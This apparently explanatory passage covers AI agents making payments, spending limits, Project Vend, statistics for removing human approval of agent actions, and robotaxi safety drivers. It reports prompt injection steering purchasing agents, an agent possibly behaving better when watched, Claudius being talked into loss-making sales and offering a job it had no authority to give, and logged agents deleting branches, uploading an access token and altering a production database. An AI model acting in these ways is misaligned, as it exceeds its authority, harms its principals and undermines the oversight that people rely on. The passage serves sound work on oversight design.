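If a misunderstanding or a prompt injection leads the agent to write $2,000 instead of $200, the buyer has to notice the error on the approval screen, which is an approval prompt like any other. Some requests are also hard to turn into conditions that software can check. One of AP2's examples is two concert tickets "close to the main stage" for up to $1,000. The protocol can check a purchase against a list of acceptable items, so the agent has to decide which seats count as close before the buyer signs.

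AP2's designers consider it infeasible to prevent prompt injection, treat every agent as a possible attacker, and rely on the signed conditions to limit the damage. A manipulated agent can still make a bad purchase, but only one that the conditions allow.

### Checkout protocols and card tokens

OpenAI and the payments company Stripe released the Agentic Commerce Protocol in the same month as AP2. It gives a chatbot a standard way to send an order to a shop. The shop returns prices and delivery options, the user confirms in the chat, and the shop charges a token that works only for that shop, up to a set amount and for a short time. The shop still ships the goods and handles returns. The shop relies on ChatGPT having asked the user, whereas AP2 gives the shop a signature it can check.

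Card networks can control an agent's spending at the point of payment. According to FF News' *Mastercard Unveils Agent Pay* (2025), Mastercard's Agentic Tokens extend the technology behind contactless phone payments and saved cards. For companies, Mastercard also offers Agent Pay for Machines, which gives each agent a credential and enforces the company's spending limits in software. A network can refuse a payment that is too large or goes to the wrong seller, but it can't tell from an ordinary card payment whether the agent ordered the right item, such as boxes of the right size.

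These schemes can be combined, since a purchase under AP2 also ends with a token. In practice, they differ in how much a seller has to do. OpenAI and Stripe's protocol works only with shops that connect to it, while an agent can enter a token that looks like a card number into an ordinary checkout form.

### What people can use in late 2026

OpenAI launched its first attempt, Instant Checkout, on September 29, 2025, using the protocol it built with Stripe and with Etsy as the first partner. The feature was gone by March 4, 2026, according to Tessa Vaughn of the news site Forkast. TechRound, a startup news site, reported that people researched products in ChatGPT but didn't buy them there, and that few merchants took part. Shopify's president said only about a dozen of its merchants were using AI tools of this kind. According to the research firm Forrester, apps inside ChatGPT can still take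 payments, but most merchants with apps seem to send customers to their own sites to pay.

OpenAI tried again on November 13, 2026, with a design that needs less from sellers. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) describes a wallet that lets agents pay without seeing the user's card details and requires a security check for every purchase. Constantin's *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’* (2026) explains that the user reviews the items, the total and the card, then approves with Face ID or a fingerprint. The card network then issues a token with its own number, security code and expiry date.

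| System | Who approves a purchase | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Instant Checkout (OpenAI and Stripe) | The user, each time | Launched September 2025, gone by March 2026 |
| ChatGPT Wallet | The user, each time | Open to US Pro subscribers since November 2026 |
| Meta's Muse | The user, each time | On offer in September 2026 |
| Mastercard's virtual card for agents | Nobody, within the cardholder's limits, unless the cardholder asks for approval | Launched September 2026 |
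| Visa Intelligent Commerce | Varies with the product built on it | Still being deployed in September 2026 |
| AP2 | The user, each time or in advance | Published specification with sample code |

The details for Meta, Mastercard and Visa come from *Mastercard and Visa want AI bots at checkout* (Sataua, 2026). Mastercard's card already lets people have an agent buy on its own, but its launch is little evidence of how many do. In a survey of US and UK fashion shoppers that Sataua cites, 7% would let an AI assistant buy without approval under conditions set in advance, and more than half were uncomfortable with AI buying for them at all. The payments company ACI Worldwide commissioned the survey, and answers about a hypothetical assistant may not predict what people do once they have one.

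Sellers can also refuse purchases by agents. United Airlines said in November that it would block agents from booking tickets, and Amazon stops them from buying on its platform, Constantin reports. OpenAI warns that other sites may block agents by accident and that fraud systems may flag legitimate purchases. Agents therefore need site owners to let them in, which undercuts the view of consultant Aaron McPherson, quoted in American Banker's *Why OpenAI's checkout 'pivot' isn't a retreat from AI payments*, that AI companies needn't build their own integrations because agents will be able to use websites made for people.

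### Choosing the limits

A person or company that lets an agent make purchases on its own can limit it in several ways. AP2 supports most of these limits, though not always directly.

| Limit | How AP2 handles it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Per purchase | A maximum for each payment | How many purchases the agent makes |
| Per day | No daily total, but a mandate can allow one capped payment a day | How many days pass before someone looks |
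| In total | A budget for each mandate | Spending under other mandates |
| By merchant | A list of allowed sellers | Poor choices at an allowed seller |
| By category | No category rule, only a list of exact products | Depends on how well the list matches the need |
| Expiry | An end time on the mandate | Anything the agent buys before then |
| Delay before payment | A range of allowed payment dates | Everything, if nobody hears about the order |

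Delaying a purchase gives the user a chance to veto it instead of requiring their approval, like level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. A delay would suit packing boxes, which can wait a day, but not concert tickets that sell out in minutes. It is useless unless the user is notified, which AP2 recommends even when an agent acts alone.

Mastercard cardholders can cap an agent's spending, restrict the agent to certain retailers or require approval before checkout. OpenAI expects that ChatGPT Wallet users will eventually set limits on spending, categories or time periods and let their agent make the purchases.

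A spending limit is more reliable when the wallet enforces it, because a model told to spend no more than $100 could still try to spend more, while a wallet that refuses larger payments will do so whatever the model decides. Even an enforced limit can fail if its units are unclear. AP2's documentation defines the maximum per payment in cents but gives an example of 100.50, which looks like dollars. A wallet that read a limit in cents as dollars would allow payments of up to a hundred times the intended amount.

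### Why a cap per purchase isn't enough

Suppose the shop lets its agent reorder boxes with a cap of $100 per purchase and no other limit. At 6 p.m. on Friday, the supplier's confirmation emails stop arriving. The agent concludes that its $90 order has failed and places it again every ten minutes. Each order is under the cap, so they all go through. By 8 a.m. on Monday, 62 hours later, the agent has placed 372 orders.

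| Limits in force | Orders placed | Amount spent |
|---|---|---|
| $100 per purchase | 372 | $33,480 |
| The same, plus $300 per day | 12 | $1,080 |
| The same, plus $500 in total | 5 | $450 |

A cap on each purchase doesn't limit an agent's total spending. If an agent makes *n* purchases under a cap of *c*, it can spend up to *n* × *c*, and the cap doesn't restrict *n*. Lowering the cap to $50 doesn't solve this, because the agent can place smaller orders more often. A dishonest seller who has manipulated the agent can also split one large charge into many small ones. The card's credit limit or the bank's fraud system might still stop the spending.

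A daily cap limits the loss only if someone checks the account. The weekend covers four calendar days, so the second row shows 12 orders rather than 3. Over 30 days without a check, the same cap would allow $8,100 in $90 orders. Only the total budget sets a fixed limit on the loss, but under AP2 it applies to one mandate, so five mandates with budgets of $500 each could cost $2,500.

AP2 also says that an agent must not reuse a mandate until it receives a signed receipt rejecting the first attempt, unless the mandate allows repeat purchases. A missing email doesn't count as a rejection. This protection depends on the agent's own software following the rule. Wallets and card networks may reject overlapping orders, but AP2 doesn't require them to, which is an odd gap in a design that treats agents as possible attackers.

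### Project Vend

Spending limits wouldn't have prevented the losses in the best-known experiment with an agent that handled money. In Project Vend, Anthropic and the AI safety evaluation company Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7, nicknamed Claudius, run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Willison's *Project Vend* quotes the agent's instructions, which were to make a profit and included a warning that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below $0.

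Claudius lost money. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), which covers the second phase, reports that staff had talked Claudius into selling products, especially tungsten cubes, at a substantial loss. It also handed out discounts indiscriminately and gave too many items away. A cap on purchases doesn't limit losses like these. If the online shop's developer let an agent issue refunds when answering complaints about the discount bug, the agent could also lose money without buying anything.

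The second phase went much better, and weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. Anthropic used newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5, and changed several other things:

- Claudius could always see what it had paid for each item.
- It had to research prices and delivery times before making an offer, which led to higher prices and longer waits but more realistic promises.
- It could collect payment before ordering, so customers couldn't leave it with the bill.
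- A second agent, Clothius, took over custom merchandise, leaving Claudius to sell food and drinks.

Anthropic counts the forced procedures among the most effective changes. But it upgraded the models at the same time, and staff had begun to tire of haggling, so the experiment can't show how much each factor contributed.

Adding an AI manager helped less. Anthropic gave Claudius a boss called Seymour Cash, which required its approval for all financial decisions and barred prices below a 50% margin. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But Cash approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused it, while refunds tripled and store credits doubled. In one message, Cash also miscalculated the gap between revenue of $2,649.20 and a target of $15,000 as $12,287.25, which is $63.55 too low. Anthropic points out that Cash and Claudius ran on the same underlying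 model and shared many blind spots, which is a good reason not to have a copy of the purchasing agent approve its purchases.

Some of the worst decisions involved too little money for any reasonable spending cap to stop them. Claudius and Cash were ready to agree in advance on a price for 400 pounds of onions to be bought in January, a contract worth $260, until a colleague told them that a 1958 US law bans such deals. Claudius, which had no authority to hire, also offered a staff member a security job at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage.

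Claudius was also easily misled about who was in charge. A staff member persuaded it, without evidence, that a whole group had voted on a name for the CEO, and it eventually announced that an employee called Mihir was the real CEO. An agent that takes instructions over chat needs a way to check who may authorise spending, and a signature is better evidence than a claim in a message.

Project Vend never tested unsupervised buying. Anthropic withheld a payment interface, so Claudius had to ask a person before it bought anything. The models used are more than a year old, and current ones would probably make fewer mistakes. Andon Labs went further in April 2026 when it opened Andon Market, a San Francisco shop with an AI shopkeeper called Luna and a starting budget of $100,000.

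### Who pays for a wrong purchase

Buyers have much the same protection against damaged goods when an agent places the order. ChatGPT Wallet keeps the card's usual protections for eligible disputes, such as a defective item, and Mastercard told Sataua that its protections would be the same for agents' purchases.

Getting a refund is harder when the seller delivers exactly what the agent ordered but the buyer didn't want it. The seller has done nothing wrong, so the buyer mostly depends on the right to return it. Shoppers in the EU and UK can cancel most online purchases within 14 days of delivery without giving a reason. That would cover the sneakers but not the concert tickets, because tickets for events on a fixed date are exempt. US federal law gives no general right to return an online purchase, so the seller's own policy usually decides. The signed basket in AP2's sample includes a 30-day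 return policy, so the buyer can at least prove what the seller promised.

The remaining cases depend on what counts as the customer's authorisation. Under US law, a credit card holder owes at most $50 for unauthorised use. But a use is unauthorised only if whoever made it had no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder got no benefit. Apparent authority means that the cardholder gave others good reason to believe they had given permission. The rules for debit cards are harsher. A customer who gives someone else the card is liable even if that person spends more than agreed, until the customer tells the bank to stop accepting that person's payments.

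Lawmakers wrote these rules for people, and how they apply to software is unsettled. A buyer who signed open mandates would probably struggle to call a purchase within those conditions unauthorised, even if a hostile web page had steered the agent towards it. The buyer would have a better case if the purchase fell outside the conditions, because the seller could have read the limits and refused. If the agent had typed a card number into a checkout form instead, the seller would have had no limits to read.

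The companies haven't settled the question either. Sataua asked Mastercard who would be responsible for an incorrect, fraudulent or unauthorised purchase by an agent. Mastercard pointed to Verifiable Intent, its record of what the cardholder authorised, but didn't specify who would pay if an agent went beyond those instructions. AP2's mandates can serve as evidence in a dispute, but the process for resolving disputes is outside the scope of its specification.

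Such records may help sellers and banks more than buyers, because a signature approving generous limits is good evidence against the person who signed. Until the rules are clearer, a buyer's best protection is to limit the possible loss. For the packing boxes, the shop could use a virtual card that works only at its usual supplier, with a total budget of a few hundred dollars that a person has to renew.

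## Working out how much evidence justifies dropping a check

Suppose the shop's agent has spent a month drafting replies to customers who ask where their order is. A person approved every reply, no customer complained, and the shop now wants the agent to send them without approval. The month without complaints is some evidence for dropping the check, but how strong it is depends on how many replies the agent drafted and how many mistakes the approvers caught.

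### What a clean record proves

The basic tool is the rule of three. If an agent completes *n* actions without a failure, and those actions are independent and representative of future ones, its failure rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. An agent with failure rate *p* completes *n* actions without a failure with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which drops to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. An agent with a higher failure rate would fail at least once in more than 95% of such runs.

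A claim of fewer than 1 failure in 10,000 actions therefore takes about 30,000 clean actions. Any failure along the way raises the number.

| Failures seen | Upper limit on the failure rate | Actions needed to claim under 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/*n* | 30,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/*n* | 47,400 |
| 2 | 6.3/*n* | 63,000 |
| 3 | 7.8/*n* | 77,500 |

A good agent can easily fail the zero-failure version of this test. If its true failure rate is 1 in 30,000, a third of the claimed rate, it has a 37% chance of completing 30,000 actions without a failure. At 1 in 100,000, the chance is 74%. An operator who expects the agent to be only slightly better than the claimed rate should plan a larger sample that allows a few failures.

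A company whose agents take 10,000 actions a day could collect evidence from 30,000 actions in three days. But a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 may still be too high for that company, because it allows about one failure a day.

The rule's two conditions are harder to meet than the count. Actions in one session aren't independent, because an agent that misreads the task at the start may get everything after it wrong. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method from the data company Scale AI for deciding whether an agent is reliable enough to deploy. The method counts repeated runs of one task as a single case and groups related cases by customer or site. If 30,000 clean actions came from 300 sessions, it is cautious to count them as 300 clean sessions, which shows only that fewer than about 1% of sessions go wrong.

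A sample can also be representative overall but provide little evidence about the actions that matter. If 300 of the 30,000 actions changed a database's structure, the limit for that kind of action is 3/300, or 1%. *CUBICS* (2026) deals with the same problem in self-driving cars by estimating a separate failure probability for each kind of situation, rather than a single probability from total mileage.

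Many published figures on agents rest on much smaller samples. Anthropic's automated reviewer missed 17% of dangerous actions, but that figure comes from only 52 real cases, so the true rate could be as low as 9% or as high as 30%. Estimating it to within five percentage points would take about 217 cases, and to within two points about 1,350. Even if the reviewer had caught all 52, its true miss rate could still be nearly 6%.

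### The limit of testing alone

For very rare failures, the rule of three requires an impractical amount of testing. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND report, calculates how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they are no worse than US drivers, who had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles without a death. Strigini (2021) estimates that 100 cars driving nonstop at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. California's minimum test mileages for robotaxis are a tiny fraction of it.

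Even safe cars will eventually be involved in deaths, and estimating their death rate to within 20% would take the same fleet about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a thread on a mailing list for safety engineers, one contributor calculated that 100,000 cars driving an hour a day, 250 days a year, would cover that distance in 14 years. The larger fleet would still have to drive just as many miles, and it would put a thousand times as many unproven cars on the road.

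Aviation ran into this limit first. Its regulators want the probability of a catastrophic failure to be at most one in a billion per flight hour, and researchers showed in the early 1990s that no feasible amount of test flying could establish this for software. Ladkin (2025), a participant in the same thread, complains that the RAND paper mentions neither of the two classic studies.

Counting clean actions is impractical for the worst things an agent can do. Showing that an agent wipes a live database less than once in 100 million actions would take 300 million actions without a wipe. A company that needs this level of safety should withhold the database password instead.

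### Adding what the operator already knows

Most operators know something about a system before they release it, and Bayesian inference lets them use that knowledge when estimating its failure rate. They start with a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate, and update it as evidence arrives. But hardly anyone can justify a complete prior. People tend to choose a mathematically convenient one, and when the record contains few or no failures, that choice largely determines the estimate.

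Conservative Bayesian inference asks for much less. The operator states one belief, such as "I am 90% confident that the failure rate is below 1 in a million", and the method finds the least favourable prior consistent with it. For a clean record, this puts the favourable 90% exactly at 1 in a million and the other 10% right at the rate the operator wants to rule out, where a bad system is hardest to tell from a good one. If θ is the prior confidence, ε the rate it refers to and *p* the rate to rule out, then after *n* clean actions:

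confidence = θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − *p*)ⁿ]

*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) applies this to the RAND problem. With 90% prior confidence that the cars are a hundred times safer than human drivers, 69 million miles without a death are enough for 95% confidence that they are at least as safe. With 10% prior confidence, it takes 476 million miles, which is more than RAND's figure. The table also shows a middle case and the results of the same formula for an agent, where the claim is under 1 failure in 10,000 actions and the prior belief concerns a failure rate of 1 in a million.

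| Prior confidence | Miles without a death | Clean agent actions |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 69 million | 7,500 |
| 50% | 273 million | 29,700 |
| 10% | 476 million | 52,000 |
| None stated (rule of three) | 275 million | 30,000 |

A strong prior cuts the testing needed by three quarters, so operators will be tempted to claim one. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, suggest basing the prior on what share of similar systems that passed similar checks turned out to be free of faults. A company could look at the agent permissions it widened after similar tests and count how many it later had to withdraw. A vendor's benchmark score wouldn't justify 90% confidence in a failure rate of 1 in a million. With this method, no amount of failure-free operation can support a claim stricter than the rate in the prior.

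### Letting a small release earn the next one

An operator rarely needs to prove that a system will be safe forever. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini, 2014) uses this to explain how aircraft certification can work. An airliner type may make 100 million flights or more in its lifetime, but only about 1,000 test flights come before certification. Those test flights can justify confidence in the first six months of service, when few aircraft are flying, but not in the whole lifetime. Six months without a failure then justify confidence in the next six, with a larger fleet.

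Confidence bootstrapping uses a system's past safe operation to support further operation. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) calculates how quickly this can proceed. The operator first states how confident it is that the system has no dangerous faults, or too few to matter over the period in question. A period of safe operation then supports a further period whose length is a certain multiple of the first.

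| Prior confidence in no dangerous faults | Future operation supported, at 95% confidence of no mishap |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2 times the clean record |
| 82% | 1 times |
| 90% | 3 times |
| 92% | 5 times |

In one example, a company is 80% confident in its car and wants 90% confidence that a test period will pass without a mishap. This supports a test period with three times as much driving as the car has already done without a mishap. The company runs one car for a month, three cars the next month and nine the month after. It then has 13 clean car-months, which support 39 more, or about 4.3 months for nine cars.

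The allowance is an amount of operation, so a growing fleet uses it up faster. If the allowance is five times the clean record, a fleet of constant size could run for five more years after one clean year. If the company adds cars at a steady rate, the allowance lasts only about a year and a half. Use of an agent can grow much faster than a car fleet, so an operator should state the allowance in actions rather than weeks.

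Bootstrapping has weaknesses. The early steps rest mostly on prior confidence, and if that confidence is misplaced, the first release may harm the people it affects. A single mishap removes all the confidence the method has built up, which Bishop and colleagues consider reasonable early on, when a safe system shouldn't have mishaps. The calculation also assumes that neither the system nor its use changes.

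Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, relax the assumption that conditions of use stay the same. In their example, a self-driving car has driven in a city in winter, and the operator wants to show that it fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 driving scenarios in summer. The operator is 80% confident that the failure rate in each season is below 1 in 10,000, and 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter, because difficult scenarios make up 9% of summer driving and 14% of winter driving.

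With 200 clean summer scenarios and no winter record, confidence in the claim is at least 84.4%. Adding 1,000 clean winter scenarios raises it to about 89.9%. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues estimate that those 1,000 winter scenarios count for about as much as 120 summer ones, and the benefit of adding more winter scenarios levels off. Old evidence is therefore still useful, but it counts for much less than new evidence.

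Their example moves from harder conditions to easier ones, while agents usually move the other way, from test servers to live ones. An operator therefore can't claim that the new conditions are no worse, and the old record may provide almost no evidence for dropping a check.

### Why a supervised record flatters the agent

Records from the supervised phase have a further problem, because supervision changes what ends up in them.

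Approvers stop some harmful actions before they do damage, so counting only the damage understates how many the agent attempted. If approvers catch 60% of harmful actions, as in Yan's experiment, the agent attempted about two and a half times as many as got through. If they catch 13.6%, as in Anthropic's, the number that got through is close to the total. More careful supervision makes the undercount larger. Operators should therefore count every harmful action the agent attempted, including those that a person refused.

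Counting refusals can mislead, because a falling number looks like progress. Companies testing self-driving cars have long tracked how often the safety driver takes over, and Zhao and colleagues call it wrong and potentially dangerous to treat this as a measure of safety. Take-overs become rarer when the car improves, but also when the driver comes to trust it and stops paying attention. A company that wants to look good on this measure also has a reason to reduce take-overs instead of accidents.

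Removing the check may also change what the agent does. A model might behave better when it can tell that someone is watching. The check also gives users a chance to correct the agent: when a user refuses an action at step three and explains why, the explanation improves the later steps, and without the check the agent carries on with its mistake. Chatrath and colleagues therefore distinguish checks on finished work from checks during the work. An operator can test a new rule for finished work on saved runs, but a rule that intervenes partway changes the rest of the run, so the operator has to try it in new runs or simulate it.

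Users also choose which jobs to hand over. They may give the agent only short, familiar tasks while they must approve each step, then give it bigger ones once the approval prompts are gone. Bishop and colleagues similarly warn against predicting a car's winter safety from summer driving.

A new model version weakens the evidence gathered on the old one. Chatrath and colleagues have a sensible rule for what to redo. If only the target or an assumption about the reviewers changes, the operator can recalculate from saved records. If the grading standard changes, the operator can regrade those records, provided they contain enough detail. If the model, its tools or its environment changes in a way that matters, the operator has to run the tests again. A newer model is often better on average, but it may still be worse at the particular action the operator wants to stop checking.

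### Shadow running, replays and planted cases

Shadow running avoids some of these problems. A system makes decisions that have no effect, and the operator compares them with what people did. The shop could keep its approval prompts for a month while an automated reviewer judges the same replies. It can start with the disagreements, but it should also check a random sample of the replies that both the reviewer and the staff allowed, because agreement with a person doesn't prove that a decision was right. In Anthropic's experiment, the testers and the reviewer sometimes let through the same dangerous command.

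Blocked actions need different treatment. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, point out that if a monitor makes a car brake and nothing happens, this doesn't show that the braking was necessary. Someone has to use data logged before the intervention to work out what would have happened without it. This is often easier for agents, since an operator can run the blocked command in an isolated copy of the project and see what it changes. For a blocked email, a person has to read it and judge. Either way, the operator learns whether the block prevented harm or stopped something harmless.

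Salako and Muhammad also show why a log should record the type of each error. In their illustration, a monitor makes 50,000 decisions with two misses and two false alarms. A log that records only the total of four errors could equally describe four misses, and they find that even cautious calculations from such logs can be dangerously optimistic. The monitor was right 99.992% of the time, but if only 40 of the situations were dangerous, it missed one in 20 of them.

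Planted cases can measure the miss rate of an automated reviewer as well as that of a person. A reviewer that catches all of about 60 planted cases has shown a miss rate below 5%, and one that catches all of about 300 has shown a rate below 1%. Planted cases are better when modeled on past incidents than on invented ones. Anthropic's internal log includes an agent that deleted remote branches after misreading an instruction, one that uploaded an engineer's access token to a shared computing cluster, and one that tried to change the structure of a production database.

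Planted cases can also save a lot of testing. If an agent attempts something harmful in fewer than 1 in 1,000 actions, and its reviewer misses fewer than 1 in 10 of those attempts, harm occurs in fewer than 1 in 10,000 actions. About 3,000 actions with no harmful attempt and 30 planted cases with no misses would support those two limits, while testing the combined limit directly would take about 30,000 actions with no harm. However, two separate 95% claims hold together with only about 90% confidence, and the planted cases have to resemble what the agent really attempts. Bishop and colleagues make a similar point about cars, where nobody can measure how well a safety monitor works separately from the car it protects. An agent and its reviewer may also fail on the same vague requests.

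None of this arithmetic accounts for how bad a failure is. Chatrath and colleagues suggest giving each failure a cost, fixed before anyone sees the results, and limiting the average cost of the worst cases. They admit that this needs a lot of data. The worst 1% of 375 test cases is only about four cases, and Chatrath and colleagues would report insufficient evidence if those were too few to support the limit. A small operator will probably do better with a separate claim for each level of harm, using statistics for the mild failures and hard limits for the severe ones.

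### What an assumption about reviewers does to the result

Many deployments keep a person for the doubtful cases, and the evidence for them then depends on how good that person is. Chatrath and colleagues tested this with 16 agent systems on 750 clinical audits. Each agent read a patient's record, answered a question such as whether the patient's kidneys were injured within 48 hours of a scan, and stated its confidence. In the arrangement they modelled, answers below a confidence threshold would go to a clinician. If *c* is the share of answers accepted without review, *a* the accuracy of those answers and *h* the share of reviewed cases that end up right, the reliability of the whole arrangement is:

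R = *c* × *a* + (1 − *c*) × *h*

Suppose answers accepted without review are right 80% of the time and the target is 85% overall. If clinicians are right on 90% of the cases they review, they have to review half of all cases. If they are right on 86%, they have to review five in six, and at 80% no amount of review reaches the target.

Chatrath and colleagues first assumed that clinicians were 90% reliable, then repeated the analysis at 80% with the same agent answers, using 31 reliability targets for each system. At 80%, the average share of cases that needed review rose from 53.0% to 76.3%, and a clinician would have had to review every case in 311 of the 496 combinations of system and target. No arrangement that let an agent decide any case alone could meet a target above 77.5%.

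No clinician took part, so both percentages are assumptions. For approval prompts, where people sometimes catch only one dangerous command in seven, 90% would be very optimistic. Chatrath and colleagues therefore also calculate the lowest reviewer accuracy at which an arrangement still meets its target. At a target of 76%, clinicians must be right in 67.7% of the cases they review in the arrangement with Claude Sonnet 5, compared with 89.0% in the one with GPT-5.6 Luna. An operator that hasn't measured its reviewers' accuracy should prefer the arrangement with Claude Sonnet 5.

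They also set each threshold on half of the cases and tested it on the other half, without adjusting it afterwards. A threshold that just reaches the target on the cases used to choose it will often miss on new ones. When they aimed exactly at the target, only 46% of the arrangements passed the test on the other half, compared with 95% when they aimed five percentage points higher.

### A gate for one permission

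The shop's order replies can show how these pieces work together. The shop sends about 200 replies a day and writes down the following rules before it starts.

| Part of the gate | Rule |
|---|---|
| Permission | The agent answers "where is my order?" messages without approval; all other messages still go to a person |
| Hard limits | It can reply only to the customer who wrote, and can see only that customer's orders |
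| Claim | Fewer than 1 in 1,000 replies are harmful, meaning that they give a wrong delivery date or promise money the shop doesn't owe |
| Sample | 3,200 consecutive drafts, each to a different customer, checked against the order records, plus 60 harmful drafts planted among them |
| Stopping rule | Decide once, after the last draft, and pass only if the checkers find all 60 planted drafts and no others |
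| Failure during the test | Approval continues, the shop fixes the cause, and the count restarts at zero, at most twice |
| Failure after release | Approval returns the same day, and the shop checks recent replies for the same error |
| Expiry | After 3,200 unsupervised replies, or when the model, its tools or the type of message changes |

At 200 replies a day, the claim still allows one harmful reply every five days. If the shop can't accept that, it needs a stricter claim, and supporting a limit of 1 in 10,000 would take about five months of drafts. The hard limits deal with the worst mistake, sending one customer's details to another.

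The checkers judge what the agent drafted, including drafts that the approver corrected or refused, so good approvers can't make the agent look better. The rule of three requires 3,000 drafts. Another 200 allow for the checkers' mistakes, because finding all 60 planted drafts shows only that they miss fewer than about 5%. Checkers who miss one harmful draft in five would need about 3,750. At a minute each, checking the 3,200 drafts and the 60 planted ones takes around 54 hours. If approving a reply takes 16 seconds, dropping approval saves the shop 53 minutes a day and recovers the checking time in about two months.

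The shop fixes the stopping rule in advance because it will be tempted to change the rule later. Suppose one harmful draft turns up and the shop decides to carry on to 4,750 drafts, which would have been enough had it planned to allow one failure. An agent that actually fails once in 1,000 drafts would then pass about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%. Restarting the count after a failure also raises the chance of passing, to about 14% over three attempts.

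The expiry rule comes from confidence bootstrapping. If the shop was 82% confident beforehand that the agent had no dangerous faults, a clean sample of 3,200 replies supports 95% confidence that the next 3,200 will cause no harm. If it was only 50% confident, the same sample supports 95% confidence for only the next 640 replies, or just over three days' worth, and the shop should check again by then.

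Switching to a new model also ends the permission, but the shop doesn't have to wait another 16 days for messages. It can save the 3,200 it has and have the new model draft answers to them offline, because a customer's question doesn't depend on how the agent answered the previous customer. Someone still has to check the new drafts, and if the shop has used those messages to improve the agent's instructions, it needs new messages for the test.

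## Taking the safety driver out of a robotaxi

Robotaxi companies have already made the decision the shop is planning. They put a trained person in the car, recorded what went wrong, and took the person out once they decided the car no longer needed one. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, has gone furthest and published the most, but it has since had to put the person back in its cars on California's freeways.

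### The job of a safety driver

A safety driver sits at the wheel while the software drives. According to *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020), Waymo's software steers, chooses the path and controls the speed, while the safety driver watches the road and the car and takes over if they see a conflict coming.

A developer who answers approval prompts gets a request to consider, but a safety driver has to notice the problem unaided and act within a second or two. Developers tire because they get too many requests to read, while safety drivers tire because they may go for hours with nothing to do. As the car improves, the driver has less reason to keep watching.

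In the worst result so far, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across the road on the evening of 18 March 2018. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and never predicted that she would cross the car's path. The safety driver had a television show playing on a phone and looked up about a second before the crash.

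Uber had already removed the protections that might have made up for this. Its engineers had switched off the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever their own software was driving, and about five months earlier Uber had cut the crew from two people to one. The investigators named the driver's inattention as the probable cause, but they also faulted Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and not guarding adequately against complacency. Footage from a camera pointed at the driver showed the driver looking away from the road for about a third of the trip. Uber could have measured how well its drivers were watching the road before it relied on one alone.

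*Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (Webb, Smith and colleagues, 2020) reports that Google's early tests, in which safety depended on human intervention, convinced the company to aim straight for level 4, where the car never needs a person to take over. Waymo still uses safety drivers for testing and runs a programme to manage their fatigue.

### After the driver gets out

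Remote staff take over a small part of the safety driver's job. Waymo's fleet response team can give information and direction to a car that can't resolve a situation itself, but the car still does all the driving. Webb and colleagues state that Waymo doesn't operate its cars by remote control. California law now distinguishes remote drivers, who need a permit, from remote assistants, who need training and an ordinary driver's licence, according to the law firm Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

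Remote assistance can run out of capacity. In December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from remote staff. So many cars sent requests at once that the staff fell behind, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. A company that staffs for the average number of requests will have too few people when many cars meet the same problem at once.

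Nobody in a remote office can brake in time to prevent a crash, so the car also needs a way to stop safely by itself. California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicles Modified Regulatory Text* (2020) uses the term "minimal risk condition" for the low-risk state a car enters when its driving system fails or a human driver doesn't respond to a request to take over. In practice, this often means pulling over. Waymo buys cars with duplicate braking and steering controls, so that a single failure doesn't prevent them from pulling over.

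Pulling over isn't always safe, though. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. Its software then misread the collision and pulled over to the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later, and Cruise never carried passengers without a driver again.

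### How Waymo decides that a car is ready

Waymo repeats the same steps in each new area. Its staff first drive the cars by hand, then let the software drive with a trained person at the wheel, and remove that person only after a formal review. When Waymo announced plans for Germany in August 2026, it said it would begin by mapping the streets and testing with specialist drivers, according to AFP's *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany* (2026).

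The last steps toward a driverless public service can be quick. In July, Holt (2026) reported in *Waymo will soon go fully autonomous in four more cities* that Waymo would drop its human supervisors in San Diego, Las Vegas, Tampa and Denver. By early September, the company was gradually opening rides to the public in all of them except Las Vegas, according to Compton (2026) in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*.

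Each review covers one version of the driving system, on one type of vehicle, for one use under stated conditions. Webb and colleagues sort the evidence into three layers. The hardware layer covers sensors, computers, brakes and steering. The behaviour layer covers whether the software avoids crashes, completes trips without help and obeys traffic rules. The operations layer includes remote support and emergency planning. A board of senior staff from safety, engineering and product resolves the safety questions that come up.

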